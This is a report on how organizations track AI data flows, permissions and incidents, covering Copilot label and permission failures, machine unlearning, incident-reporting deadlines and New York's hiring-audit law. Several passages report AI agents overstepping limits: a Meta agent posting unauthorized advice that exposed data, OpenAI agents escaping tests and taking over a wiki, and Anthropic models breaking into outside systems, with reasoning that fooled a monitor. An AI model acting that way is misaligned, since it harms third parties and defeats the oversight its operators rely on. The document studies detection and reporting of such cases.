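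Lineage also breaks in other ordinary ways. An employee who exports a table to a spreadsheet and emails it creates a copy outside the logged systems. Joining two tables can create sensitive data that neither contained, as when one lists employee numbers with sick days and the other matches those numbers to names. Training is the hardest case, because no value inside the finished model corresponds to a particular input. Lineage can show that a table was used to train a model, but not which of the model's answers a given row affected.

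Another approach is to give data a tag that travels with it. Since July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the data it used. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) tested this with an invented company acquisition. Copilot turned a "Highly Confidential" conversation into a report, which got the same label without anyone applying it.

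The label reflects where the content came from, not how sensitive it is, so a harmless paragraph can end up with the strictest label. As people reuse labeled material, restrictions can spread to more and more data, a problem known as label creep. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists label creep and reclassification (changing a label that no longer fits) among the difficulties of the company's own tags.

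### The Facebook memo and what Meta built

In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business wrote an internal memo about the company's lack of data lineage, which Vice obtained and reported the next year. They compared user data to ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" They wrote that Facebook did not have enough control over how its systems used data to promise confidently that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose, although regulators expected such promises.

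The GDPR generally bars organizations from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Users gave Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and the company also used the numbers for friend suggestions and advertising until journalists and academics exposed the practice.

A Facebook spokesperson replied that the memo did not describe the company's "extensive processes and controls" and that it was inaccurate to conclude from it that Facebook was breaking the law. The spokesperson said the memo reflected technical solutions the company was building to scale up its existing measures. Company representatives acknowledged in a call with Vice that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data. They also said the company already had some mechanisms, such as a flag that follows data whose owner has opted out of its use for advertising.

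The memo and the reply are compatible, because human reviewers can keep a company within the law in the cases they examine even if nobody can say where the rest of the data went. The engineers were calling for change, so they had a reason to stress the gaps. But the company did not dispute their main point in its reply, that Facebook could not confidently make promises about particular data. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called everything Facebook did with people's data illegal, which goes further than the passages Vice quoted.

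Meta, as the company is now called, has since published a good deal about its attempts to fix this. Meta (2024) introduces Policy Zones, software that controls data flows as they happen, and says the company needed to rely less on spot checks by human auditors. Meta (2025) describes a version for the data warehouse that supplies its AI training.

*Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (Meta, 2025) describes a system that follows a user's interactions with Meta's AI glasses from the web servers into logs and tables, and then into training jobs and the saved versions of the resulting models. The system also records which version of a model an app calls, what the app sends and what comes back. A training job that uses protected data starts only if Meta's rules permit every dataset in the job for that purpose. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance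 and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that Meta's map of its data flows had billions of links by June 2026.

Meta first tried to have each system report its own data flows, but progress was slow. It did better with shared code libraries that record the flows automatically. The IRS had a similar problem when it relied on staff to submit their AI tools.

These accounts all come from Meta itself. The company says it measures how much of its data the lineage system covers, but its January 2025 description gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how complete the coverage is. Few other organizations could spend years building such a system.

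### Old permissions and new assistants

Many organizations first face the question of what data AI could open when they use an office assistant. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that more than 30 million people have paid licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot. When an employee asks such an assistant a question, it searches the emails, files and chats the employee is allowed to open and passes relevant extracts to a language model, which writes the answer.

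The assistant therefore inherits the employee's permissions, including any the employee should never have had. NHS England's guidance *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which the UK's data protection regulator has reviewed, warns that Copilot may show people data they should not have access to or did not know they could see. Many NHS organizations share one Microsoft environment, so staff at one organization could also find files that another had left public.

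Suppose the logistics company has 400 employees. In 2019, a personnel manager saved a spreadsheet of salaries and sick leave in a shared folder. Three colleagues couldn't open it, so the manager gave access to the whole company. For seven years, only those four people have known where the file is. Then the company switches on an assistant, and a driver asks what depot managers earn. The assistant searches everything the driver is allowed to open, finds the spreadsheet and answers.

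The number of people who could easily find the file rose from four to 400, though nobody broke in or changed a permission and the number who could open it stayed at 400. The company's GDPR record correctly lists salary data under payroll, and the spreadsheet appears in the assistant's logs only after someone's question retrieves it. To find the problem beforehand, the company would have had to list the files that everyone can open and check them for personal data.

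Redmond, an experienced practitioner, thinks this situation was common when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023. He says permissions had gone unmanaged for years and security depended on obscurity. Neither he nor NHS England gives a figure for how common it was.

A company could measure excess access by comparing what people can open with what they do open. If a driver can open 60,000 files and opened 300 of them last year, 99.5% of that access went unused. Some of it may still be justified, since staff need access to the emergency plan even if they never open it. The comparison shows where to look first, but someone who knows the work has to decide which permissions to remove.

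NHS England advises organizations to check what information they hold before adopting Copilot, limit each account's access to what the user's job requires, and delete records past their retention period. Administrators can also hide whole sites from Copilot or block it from processing files with certain labels. These last two controls work only if somebody has already recognized the material as sensitive, and nobody had labeled the 2019 spreadsheet.

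Excess access can also make an outside attack worse. Fortune (2025) reported a flaw in Copilot, since fixed, that could have exposed confidential data the assistant could reach. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

An organization can label an email "Confidential" and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) demonstrates this with a labeled test email about a fictitious project. When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. But in January and February 2026, a coding error let Copilot Chat summarize labeled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

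Customers first reported the fault on January 21, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* uses Microsoft's alerts to trace what happened next. Microsoft did not log the problem until February 3, but within three hours it had identified a code issue and begun to deploy a fix. In its alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", and the fault went largely unnoticed until BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

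On February 19, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers, so the fault lasted about four weeks for some of them. It may have lasted longer, because The Stack could not establish whether the fault began on January 21 or users first reported it that day.

Microsoft gave the same statement to The Stack and to ITPro, which reported it in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The company said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It conceded that Copilot was meant to exclude protected content and had not done so.

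The point about access is plausible, since users had written the emails themselves. But customers had set the policy to keep an AI system from processing those emails, not to control who could read them, and in two folders the system processed them anyway. An employee could have asked for a project summary and pasted it into an unprotected document without realizing that part of it came from a confidential email. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked within organizations.

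A company that had written in its impact assessment that Copilot did not process confidential email would have been wrong for those weeks, even though its settings were correct. The Copilot specialist who wrote the Project Bunny test had an affected system and learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

Organizations can run the same test by putting a labeled dummy email in each folder and asking the assistant about it every month. A test run right after a policy is set is unreliable, because new policies can take days to start working (Redmond, 2026, *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*).

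### Agents with their own credentials

An assistant that inherits permissions should open only what the person asking could open. This limit doesn't apply when an agent has its own account. Suppose the logistics company builds an agent to answer questions about shifts and leave, and gives its account access to the whole personnel database. A depot manager is allowed to see the records of 25 employees, but the agent can open all 400. Only the agent's instructions keep the manager from seeing the other 375, and a language model may not follow its instructions every time. The database may also log only the agent's account, so the company can't tell from the log which manager asked.

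The company can have the agent pass on each employee's identity, so that the database applies that employee's permissions. This doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight, when no employee is making a request. Someone then has to decide what access the task requires. It is easy to grant too much, because people complain when an agent with too little access fails, whereas one with too much seems to work perfectly. To protect the most sensitive data, NHS England advises that Copilot agents should not access patient record or triage systems, even where they are able to.

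Agents also complicate lineage. An agent might read a protected table, write a summary and save it in a folder with wider access. Unless the summary inherits the table's restrictions, people who could not open the original can now read part of it.

A complete list of an AI agent's permissions would not have predicted a data exposure at Meta, because the exposure came from an employee acting on the agent's advice, not from the agent's own access. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that someone asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had the agent analyze it. The agent posted a reply without permission. An employee followed its advice, which exposed large amounts of data for more than two hours to engineers who were not authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and gave it its second-highest severity rating.

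### Deleting a record from a trained model

If a company deletes a file that its assistant reads while running, the assistant can no longer open it. Copies may survive. Copilot, for instance, stores prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, so an answer that quotes the file can remain there after the file is deleted. But the company can find and delete those copies too.

Training is different because it usually leaves no separate copy of the record to delete. Training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Each adjustment builds on all the earlier ones, so the effect of one record becomes mixed with the effects of everything after it.

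A model with a single parameter can show why it is difficult to remove one record's influence after training. The parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number in the training data. The first record is 10, which moves it to 5. The second is 20, which moves it to 12.5. The person behind the first record then asks for erasure. Subtracting the 5 that the first record added would leave 7.5, but a model trained on the second record alone would have ended at 10, because its step toward 20 would have started from 0 and been larger. The correct subtraction is therefore 2.5. Retraining without the first record is easy here, but it takes far more computation for a large language model, which has billions of parameters and may have trained on trillions of tokens.

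The CV screener's vendor could repeat its fine-tuning in a few hours on one modern AI chip, so it could collect erasure requests and retrain every month without those applicants' data. The base model's maker is unlikely to retrain for one person, because the original training took about 60,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning.

Developers can respond to an erasure request with less computation than retraining the whole system. They can train separate models on separate portions of the data and combine their answers, so that they need to retrain only the model trained on the record in question. They can also adjust a finished model to make it forget something, a technique called machine unlearning. Tests can show that the adjusted model no longer reveals the information in response to the prompts tried, but they can't rule out that another prompt would bring it out. A filter that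 blocks certain answers takes even less computation, but it leaves the record's influence in the model.

To retrain or adjust the right models, a developer has to know which ones used the record. This requires lineage like Meta's, which links tables to training jobs and saved models. A vendor that deletes its old applications after training, perhaps to protect privacy, may no longer be able to tell whether it used a particular applicant's record. If it has published the model, other people may have copies that it can't withdraw.

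The right to erasure covers personal data, so it applies to a model only if the model contains some. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data has to be decided case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through prompts, is insignificant.

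The GDPR itself may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position for revising it. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that their proposal would expressly allow organizations to process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of a legitimate interest. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

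Under the current GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and a successful objection is a ground for erasure. But someone who learns only after training that their record was used will be objecting after it has already influenced the model. The company can honestly promise them that it will delete the record from its databases and leave it out of future training. It can promise to remove the record's influence from existing models only if it knows which ones used the record and is prepared to retrain them.

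## Noticing that an AI system has caused harm

A company can know which AI systems it runs, which models they contain and which data they can access, and still not notice when one of them harms somebody. The company can learn these facts by inspecting its contracts, software and permissions. But harm often happens outside the company, to a rejected applicant or a discharged patient, so the company needs a way to find out about it.

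Two articles of the AI Act depend directly on the ability to notice harm. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting evidence on how a system performs for as long as customers use it. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns.

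### From a harm to a report

Six things have to happen before an authority hears of a harm. The system records some sign of the problem, somebody looks at the record, and that person recognizes an AI failure. Then somebody establishes the cause, somebody tells the company legally required to report it, and the company files a report.

Suppose an update makes the logistics company's CV screener treat gaps in employment as missing information and rank those applicants last. Most of them are women who took time off to raise children. The first step succeeds only if the service saves its rankings. The second fails if recruiters open only the top ten applications. The third fails if a recruiter who does scroll down finds a strong candidate in last place, blames a badly formatted CV and moves the candidate up by hand without investigating.

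To establish the cause, the vendor would have to compare rankings from before and after the update. The employer can't easily do that, but it can report the odd ranking if the recruiter knows whom to tell and the employer has a working contact at the vendor. If each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, 53% of harms would be reported, compared with 26% if each step succeeded 80% of the time.

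The time between steps matters too. In the Copilot fault of early 2026, customers reported the problem 13 days before Microsoft logged it. Delay can also destroy evidence. Article 73 forbids a provider investigating a serious incident from altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. The European Commission lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to watch for. But a vendor that updates its product every week may have replaced the faulty version several times before anyone suspects an incident.

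Large AI developers automate much of the early work. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen what users type and what the model answers, slower programs that re-examine flagged exchanges, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These tools mostly look for harmful content or violations of the developer's policies. A ranked list of applicants contains neither, so all three would probably miss the CV screener's fault.

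The same researchers compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, and two explicitly described a way to attribute outputs further down the supply chain. The policies may not reflect everything the companies do internally. A person harmed by a product may not know which model it uses, so a reporting channel at the model's developer helps only if someone can identify the model.

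### Which event starts the clock

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets different deadlines for different harms. California and New York use other definitions and other limits.

| Rule | Time limit | What starts the clock | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 73: high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | No |
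| AI Act, Art. 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The article names no event | No |
| SB 53 (California): frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | One kind does: deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act (New York): frontier models | 72 hours | The developer's own knowledge of the incident | As in California |

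The limits in Article 73 are the latest permissible dates. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If the vendor of the CV screener learns of the skewed rankings on March 1 and traces them to its update on March 6, it must report then rather than wait until March 16. If it is still investigating on March 16, it can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. After a death, the provider must report immediately even if it only suspects that the system was responsible.

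The words "where applicable, the deployer" leave it unclear whose awareness starts the 15-day limit. If the employer becomes aware of the problem on March 1 but does not reach the vendor until March 12, the vendor has four days left if the employer's awareness counts, or a full 15 if only the vendor's does. The European Commission says the limit runs from the provider's awareness, but it refers to the "provider/deployer" when discussing critical infrastructure.

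None of these reporting deadlines is counted from when the harm occurs. A vendor whose screener had discriminated for three years would still be on time if it reported the problem in the same week it discovered it. Because a company can't miss a deadline for harm it never discovers, the deadlines also give it a reason not to look.

The duties also start at different times. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). Article 73 will have little practical effect on a CV screener until the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

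### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers only harms that have already happened. If the recruiter spots the faulty rankings before anyone is rejected, Article 73 doesn't require the vendor to report them.

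The European Commission's draft counts indirect harm. It treats a system as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without the system's failure, or probably would not have. In one of its examples, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed. The system is still a cause even though the employer makes the final choice. The draft excludes harm that comes from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, so whoever decides whether an event is reportable first needs the logs to find out what the user did.

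Limiting mandatory reports to serious harm makes sense because somebody at the authority has to read each one, and thousands of trivial reports would bury the important ones. But Sidhu and colleagues, in making the case for wider reporting, note that a harm that looks trivial in one company can be severe when it recurs in a thousand. They add that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

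The most capable general-purpose models come closest to having one. Their providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Under the Code, they report serious incidents within two to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Near misses do not trigger a report, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code mentions them in three places, including as grounds for a provider to reassess its whole safety framework.

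The report in that title is about a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over and filled with their own messages. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account points to a breach of fundamental-rights law. A company may still have reasons to report, since under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company already under scrutiny might look worse if it relied on a narrow reading of the definition. The filing shows that at least one developer reports doubtful cases when they are already attracting attention, but it is little evidence of whether developers report cases that outsiders don't know about.

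### Harms that look like ordinary results

A crashed service produces an error message, but a biased rejection by an AI hiring screener looks like any other rejection in the employer's records. The employer finds out how well the people it hired perform, so it may eventually notice that the screener recommends poor candidates, but it never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. An employer could therefore be satisfied with a screener that turns away good applicants from one ethnic group, as long as the people it recommends are competent.

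Comparing outcomes between groups would reveal the bias, but only with large numbers of applicants. Suppose the screener shortlists 20% of majority applicants and 12% of equally qualified minority applicants. By the formula used earlier to calculate how many answers are needed to tell two models apart, the employer would need about 325 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40 people from the minority apply each year, that would take about eight years. Even with unlimited majority applicants for comparison, it would take more than three years.

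If the vendor serves 50 employers like this one, it handles 2,000 minority applicants a year and would have 325 within two months. But it may not know anyone's ethnic origin, or whom each employer went on to interview. The employer could obtain some of this information but has too few applicants, so neither company can detect the bias without the other's help.

This comparison matters more under the European Commission's draft, which would make breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". The draft gives the exclusion of candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example. A single biased rejection would therefore probably not be a serious incident, but a pattern of them would be.

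Some harms are so widely spread that providers and deployers may be unable to detect them, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. But a rejected applicant, for example, sees only their own rejection. Under the AI Act, applicants receive notice that a system was involved, which at least gives them a reason to ask about it. A trade union or an equality body that collects many complaints could find a pattern among them.

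### Hospitals

Hospitals, unlike employers, often learn later whether a prediction was right. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. If the patient returns a week later, seriously ill, the hospital's records will contain the correct diagnosis.

People who see in the record that a doctor missed a diagnosis may not connect the error with the AI system that scored the patient's risk. The case looks like an ordinary medical error unless the hospital also saved the risk score and somebody compares it with the doctor's diagnosis.

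A hospital can check a system by looking at all the patients who turned out to have a condition and counting how many the system had scored as low risk. If the vendor states that its product misses 10% of cases, a hospital that treats 50 patients with the condition each year should expect about five misses. If it counts ten, it has good reason to investigate, because a system that performs as promised would miss ten or more in only about one year in 40. Eight misses would be harder to interpret, because such a system would miss eight or more in about one year in eight.

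Checking for bias is harder because it requires dividing the same patients into smaller groups. If ten of the 50 patients belong to an ethnic minority, the hospital should expect one miss among them. Two misses would be double the promised rate, but a system that performs as promised would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. A hospital with 50 cases a year therefore has a fair chance of noticing that a system has become much less accurate overall, but very little chance of noticing that it is much less accurate for a minority. Hospitals could improve their chances by pooling their results.

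When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) of the EU AI Act limits reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law. Other harm to patients is reported under the medical device regulations, which define an incident more broadly to include any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, as well as inadequate information from the manufacturer.

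This avoids making manufacturers report the same injury twice. But it leaves the AI Act's reporting rules to cover discrimination, the kind of harm a single hospital is least likely to detect from its own figures. A manufacturer that collects outcomes from many hospitals might find it, if the hospitals record relevant patient characteristics and share the results. Without such an arrangement, a lack of reports of biased medical AI would be weak evidence that the systems are fair.

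### Who noticed 480 public failures

The broadest attempt to measure who notices AI failures is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026). It covers 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near-harms. An organization's internal monitoring revealed only 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

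The researchers started with 1,365 records and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment. A text search and a manual review left 1,123. They then removed malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568. Finally, they removed scams, impersonation and copyright disputes.

They scored the remaining 480 cases against the AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the GDPR. Software searched the reports and the database's fields for signs that an organization had done what each provision requires. For example, words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns counted as evidence that the organization had withdrawn the system. The software then classified each case as "compliant", "partially compliant", "non-compliant" or "insufficient evidence".

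By this method, 77.1% of incidents failed to comply with Article 72, on post-market monitoring. That figure doesn't measure how many organizations broke the law, because the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply when the study appeared. Even under the original timetable, they were due to start in August 2026. Article 72 also covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, while the database includes many kinds of incidents from around the world.

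The figure also doesn't show how many organizations lacked monitoring. A newspaper article about a chatbot's bad advice may not mention how the company monitors it, because the reporter didn't ask or the company didn't answer. The study's most extreme result, that 99.6% of incidents showed no evidence of a data protection impact assessment, has the same weakness. Organizations seldom publish these assessments, so reports about an incident would rarely mention one. The paper's list of coding rules also has no entry for the GDPR article that requires these assessments.

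Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to a comparison between the two groups of incidents. Of those that organizations detected internally, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. The researchers call internal monitoring "a strong indicator of better compliance" and suggest that it plausibly improves compliance.

But the study used the way an incident came to light as one of its two criteria for scoring compliance with Article 72. Organizations that detected their own incidents got credit for monitoring, so the 17-fold difference is largely a product of the scoring. The statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it does not correct for how compliance was scored.

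The counts of 24 and 456 do not depend on the compliance scores, but they have a selection bias, which the researchers acknowledge. A company that finds a fault and fixes it quietly usually has no reason to tell anyone, so the case never enters the database. If companies had detected 1,000 comparable failures and only 24 had become public, while all 456 that outsiders found had become public, companies would have detected 69% of the total and the database would look the same. The 5% is therefore the share of public failures that companies detected, and their share of all failures is unknown.

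The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that someone outside the organization revealed nearly all the AI failures that became public. Companies may catch other failures privately, but in these cases they either did not catch the failure first or did not disclose it first. Legal deadlines may therefore often start running when someone complains or a journalist calls.

Another result supports this, although it is based on keywords. In 57.5% of the incidents, the organization recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Many of these organizations could evidently act on a problem once they knew of it.

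Some rules already draw on outsiders to detect incidents. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies following the EU Code of Practice must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. The California Legislature required the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents.

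### What automatic monitors miss

A company's internal records avoid the bias of public databases because they include faults that outsiders never hear about. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. These covered hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, such as the service that gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, and an equal number from other cloud services.

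| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that automatic monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

"People" here includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. The 38.3% measures how often Microsoft's automatic monitoring failed to raise the alarm first, at a company with long experience of running cloud services. It isn't comparable to the 95% of public incidents that outsiders revealed, because Microsoft's engineers are insiders.

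Most of these incidents harmed nobody. Among the severe cases classified by hand, 49.8% were slow or partly unavailable services and 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or other resources. The remaining 14.5% were invalid outputs. In these cases, the service ran normally but returned a poor answer, or a content filter let through harmful material or blocked something harmless.

That last group most resembles the harms that AI laws address, and Chen and colleagues report that users often identified these cases. The way a typical monitor works explains why. One example in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A request that returns a wrong answer has not failed in this sense, so the monitor counts it as a success. To catch the error, the company would need a monitor that can check whether the answer is right.

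A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. If the threshold in this example were 1%, the monitor would catch smaller faults but would also react to harmless fluctuations, and investigating those would delay engineers' response to real incidents. The monitors for generative AI already had nearly three times the false alarm rate of the others.

Relying on people is slower than relying on monitors, which attach diagnostic information to their reports and sent more than 90% of them to the right team at the first attempt. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the reports that came from people. Generative AI incidents took 72% longer on average to bring under control than incidents in other services. The researchers attribute the delay partly to immature monitoring and the difficulty of diagnosing a model that gives strange answers.

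Some of these problems may have been temporary. Nearly half of the generative AI services in the study were still in development or in preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The data also end in February 2024, so Microsoft's monitoring may be considerably better now. But more experience with the same kind of monitor would not help Microsoft detect wrong answers that arrive on time.

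### Anthropic's late discoveries

Even a company with complete records and the staff to analyze them can overlook serious incidents for months. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found out.

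| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of four incidents occurs |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in the first announcement occurs |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to review its past tests |
| July 24 | It has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | It notifies its testing partner and the three organizations |
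| July 30 | It publishes its account |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| September 9 | It discloses that incident and revises its explanation |

Anthropic had transcripts of everything the models did, but the April incident went unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. Once Anthropic's staff looked for such cases, they found three in one day among 141,006 test runs.

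Anthropic detected the incidents by reviewing its own records, but only after another company disclosed a similar incident. This would have made the case awkward to classify in the study of the AI Incident Database. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly, would have helped.

Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, a public software registry's automatic security checks removed a harmful package that a Claude model had uploaded, but Anthropic did not learn from the removal that one of its models was responsible.

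The first search was also incomplete, because it missed a group of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, a Claude model reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity.

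This search was possible because Anthropic keeps the transcripts and can pay for a model to read millions of them. An employer that uses a CV screener may hold no logs. In the same case, a review of 141,006 runs left out the set that mattered, so a company can't tell how complete a search was from the number of records it covered.

Establishing the cause took longer than finding the incidents. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

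A 15-day deadline counted from July 24 would have fallen on August 8, between the company's two explanations. A report filed with the authorities on time would have covered three of the four incidents and given a cause that the company later revised. This is a strong argument for rules that accept incomplete first reports and require later updates, as the EU Code of Practice does.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that can block a model while it is working caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious misbehavior because it accepted the model's mistaken insistence that it was in a simulation. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its actions can repeat the system's mistakes.

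Outside testers can also notice problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, after one of the same models took unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

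## How a rule fails when a capacity is missing

A rule can fail in at least six ways when an organization lacks one of the four capacities. The organization can cause the failure without intending to, for example by never learning that the rule applies or by certifying something that nobody there has checked.

| How the rule fails | Mechanism | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| The system never comes into scope | Nobody knows about the system, or somebody decides that the definition doesn't cover it | The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for years because officials thought it had no reportable AI, while it used machine learning against loan fraud |
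| A duty lands on a party that cannot perform it | The party with the duty has no access to the model or the data | Immigration and Customs Enforcement must monitor an app whose matching models it does not own, train or test |
| The organization makes statements it cannot back | Somebody gives an assurance without records to check it against | Facebook's engineers wrote that the company could not confidently make the promises about data use that regulators expected |
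| The reporting clock never starts | The deadline runs from discovery, and nobody discovers the harm | An incident lay unnoticed in Anthropic's own transcripts for at least six months |
| Looking creates liability | A test can produce evidence against the company that ran it | Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them |
| The regulator cannot tell compliance from breach | Both leave the same public record | A New York employer that has published no audit may have no covered tool, or may be ignoring the law |

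New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring algorithms, has run into versions of all six. It has been in force since 2023, so researchers and state auditors have had time to examine the results. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools do not begin until December 2027.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

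An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4 as long as it published the figure, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

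### Employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

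Suppose two New York companies buy the same CV screener. One gives the ranking 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, while the other does the reverse. The law covers only the second company. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly consider themselves not covered if human managers play the predominant role. To apply this test honestly, an employer would have to know how much its recruiters rely on the ranking, and the recruiters may not know themselves.

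A New York employer that decides its tool is not covered by the law publishes nothing, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. US agencies have similar latitude when they move a use out of the high-impact category, but they still have to list the use.

### What employers posted

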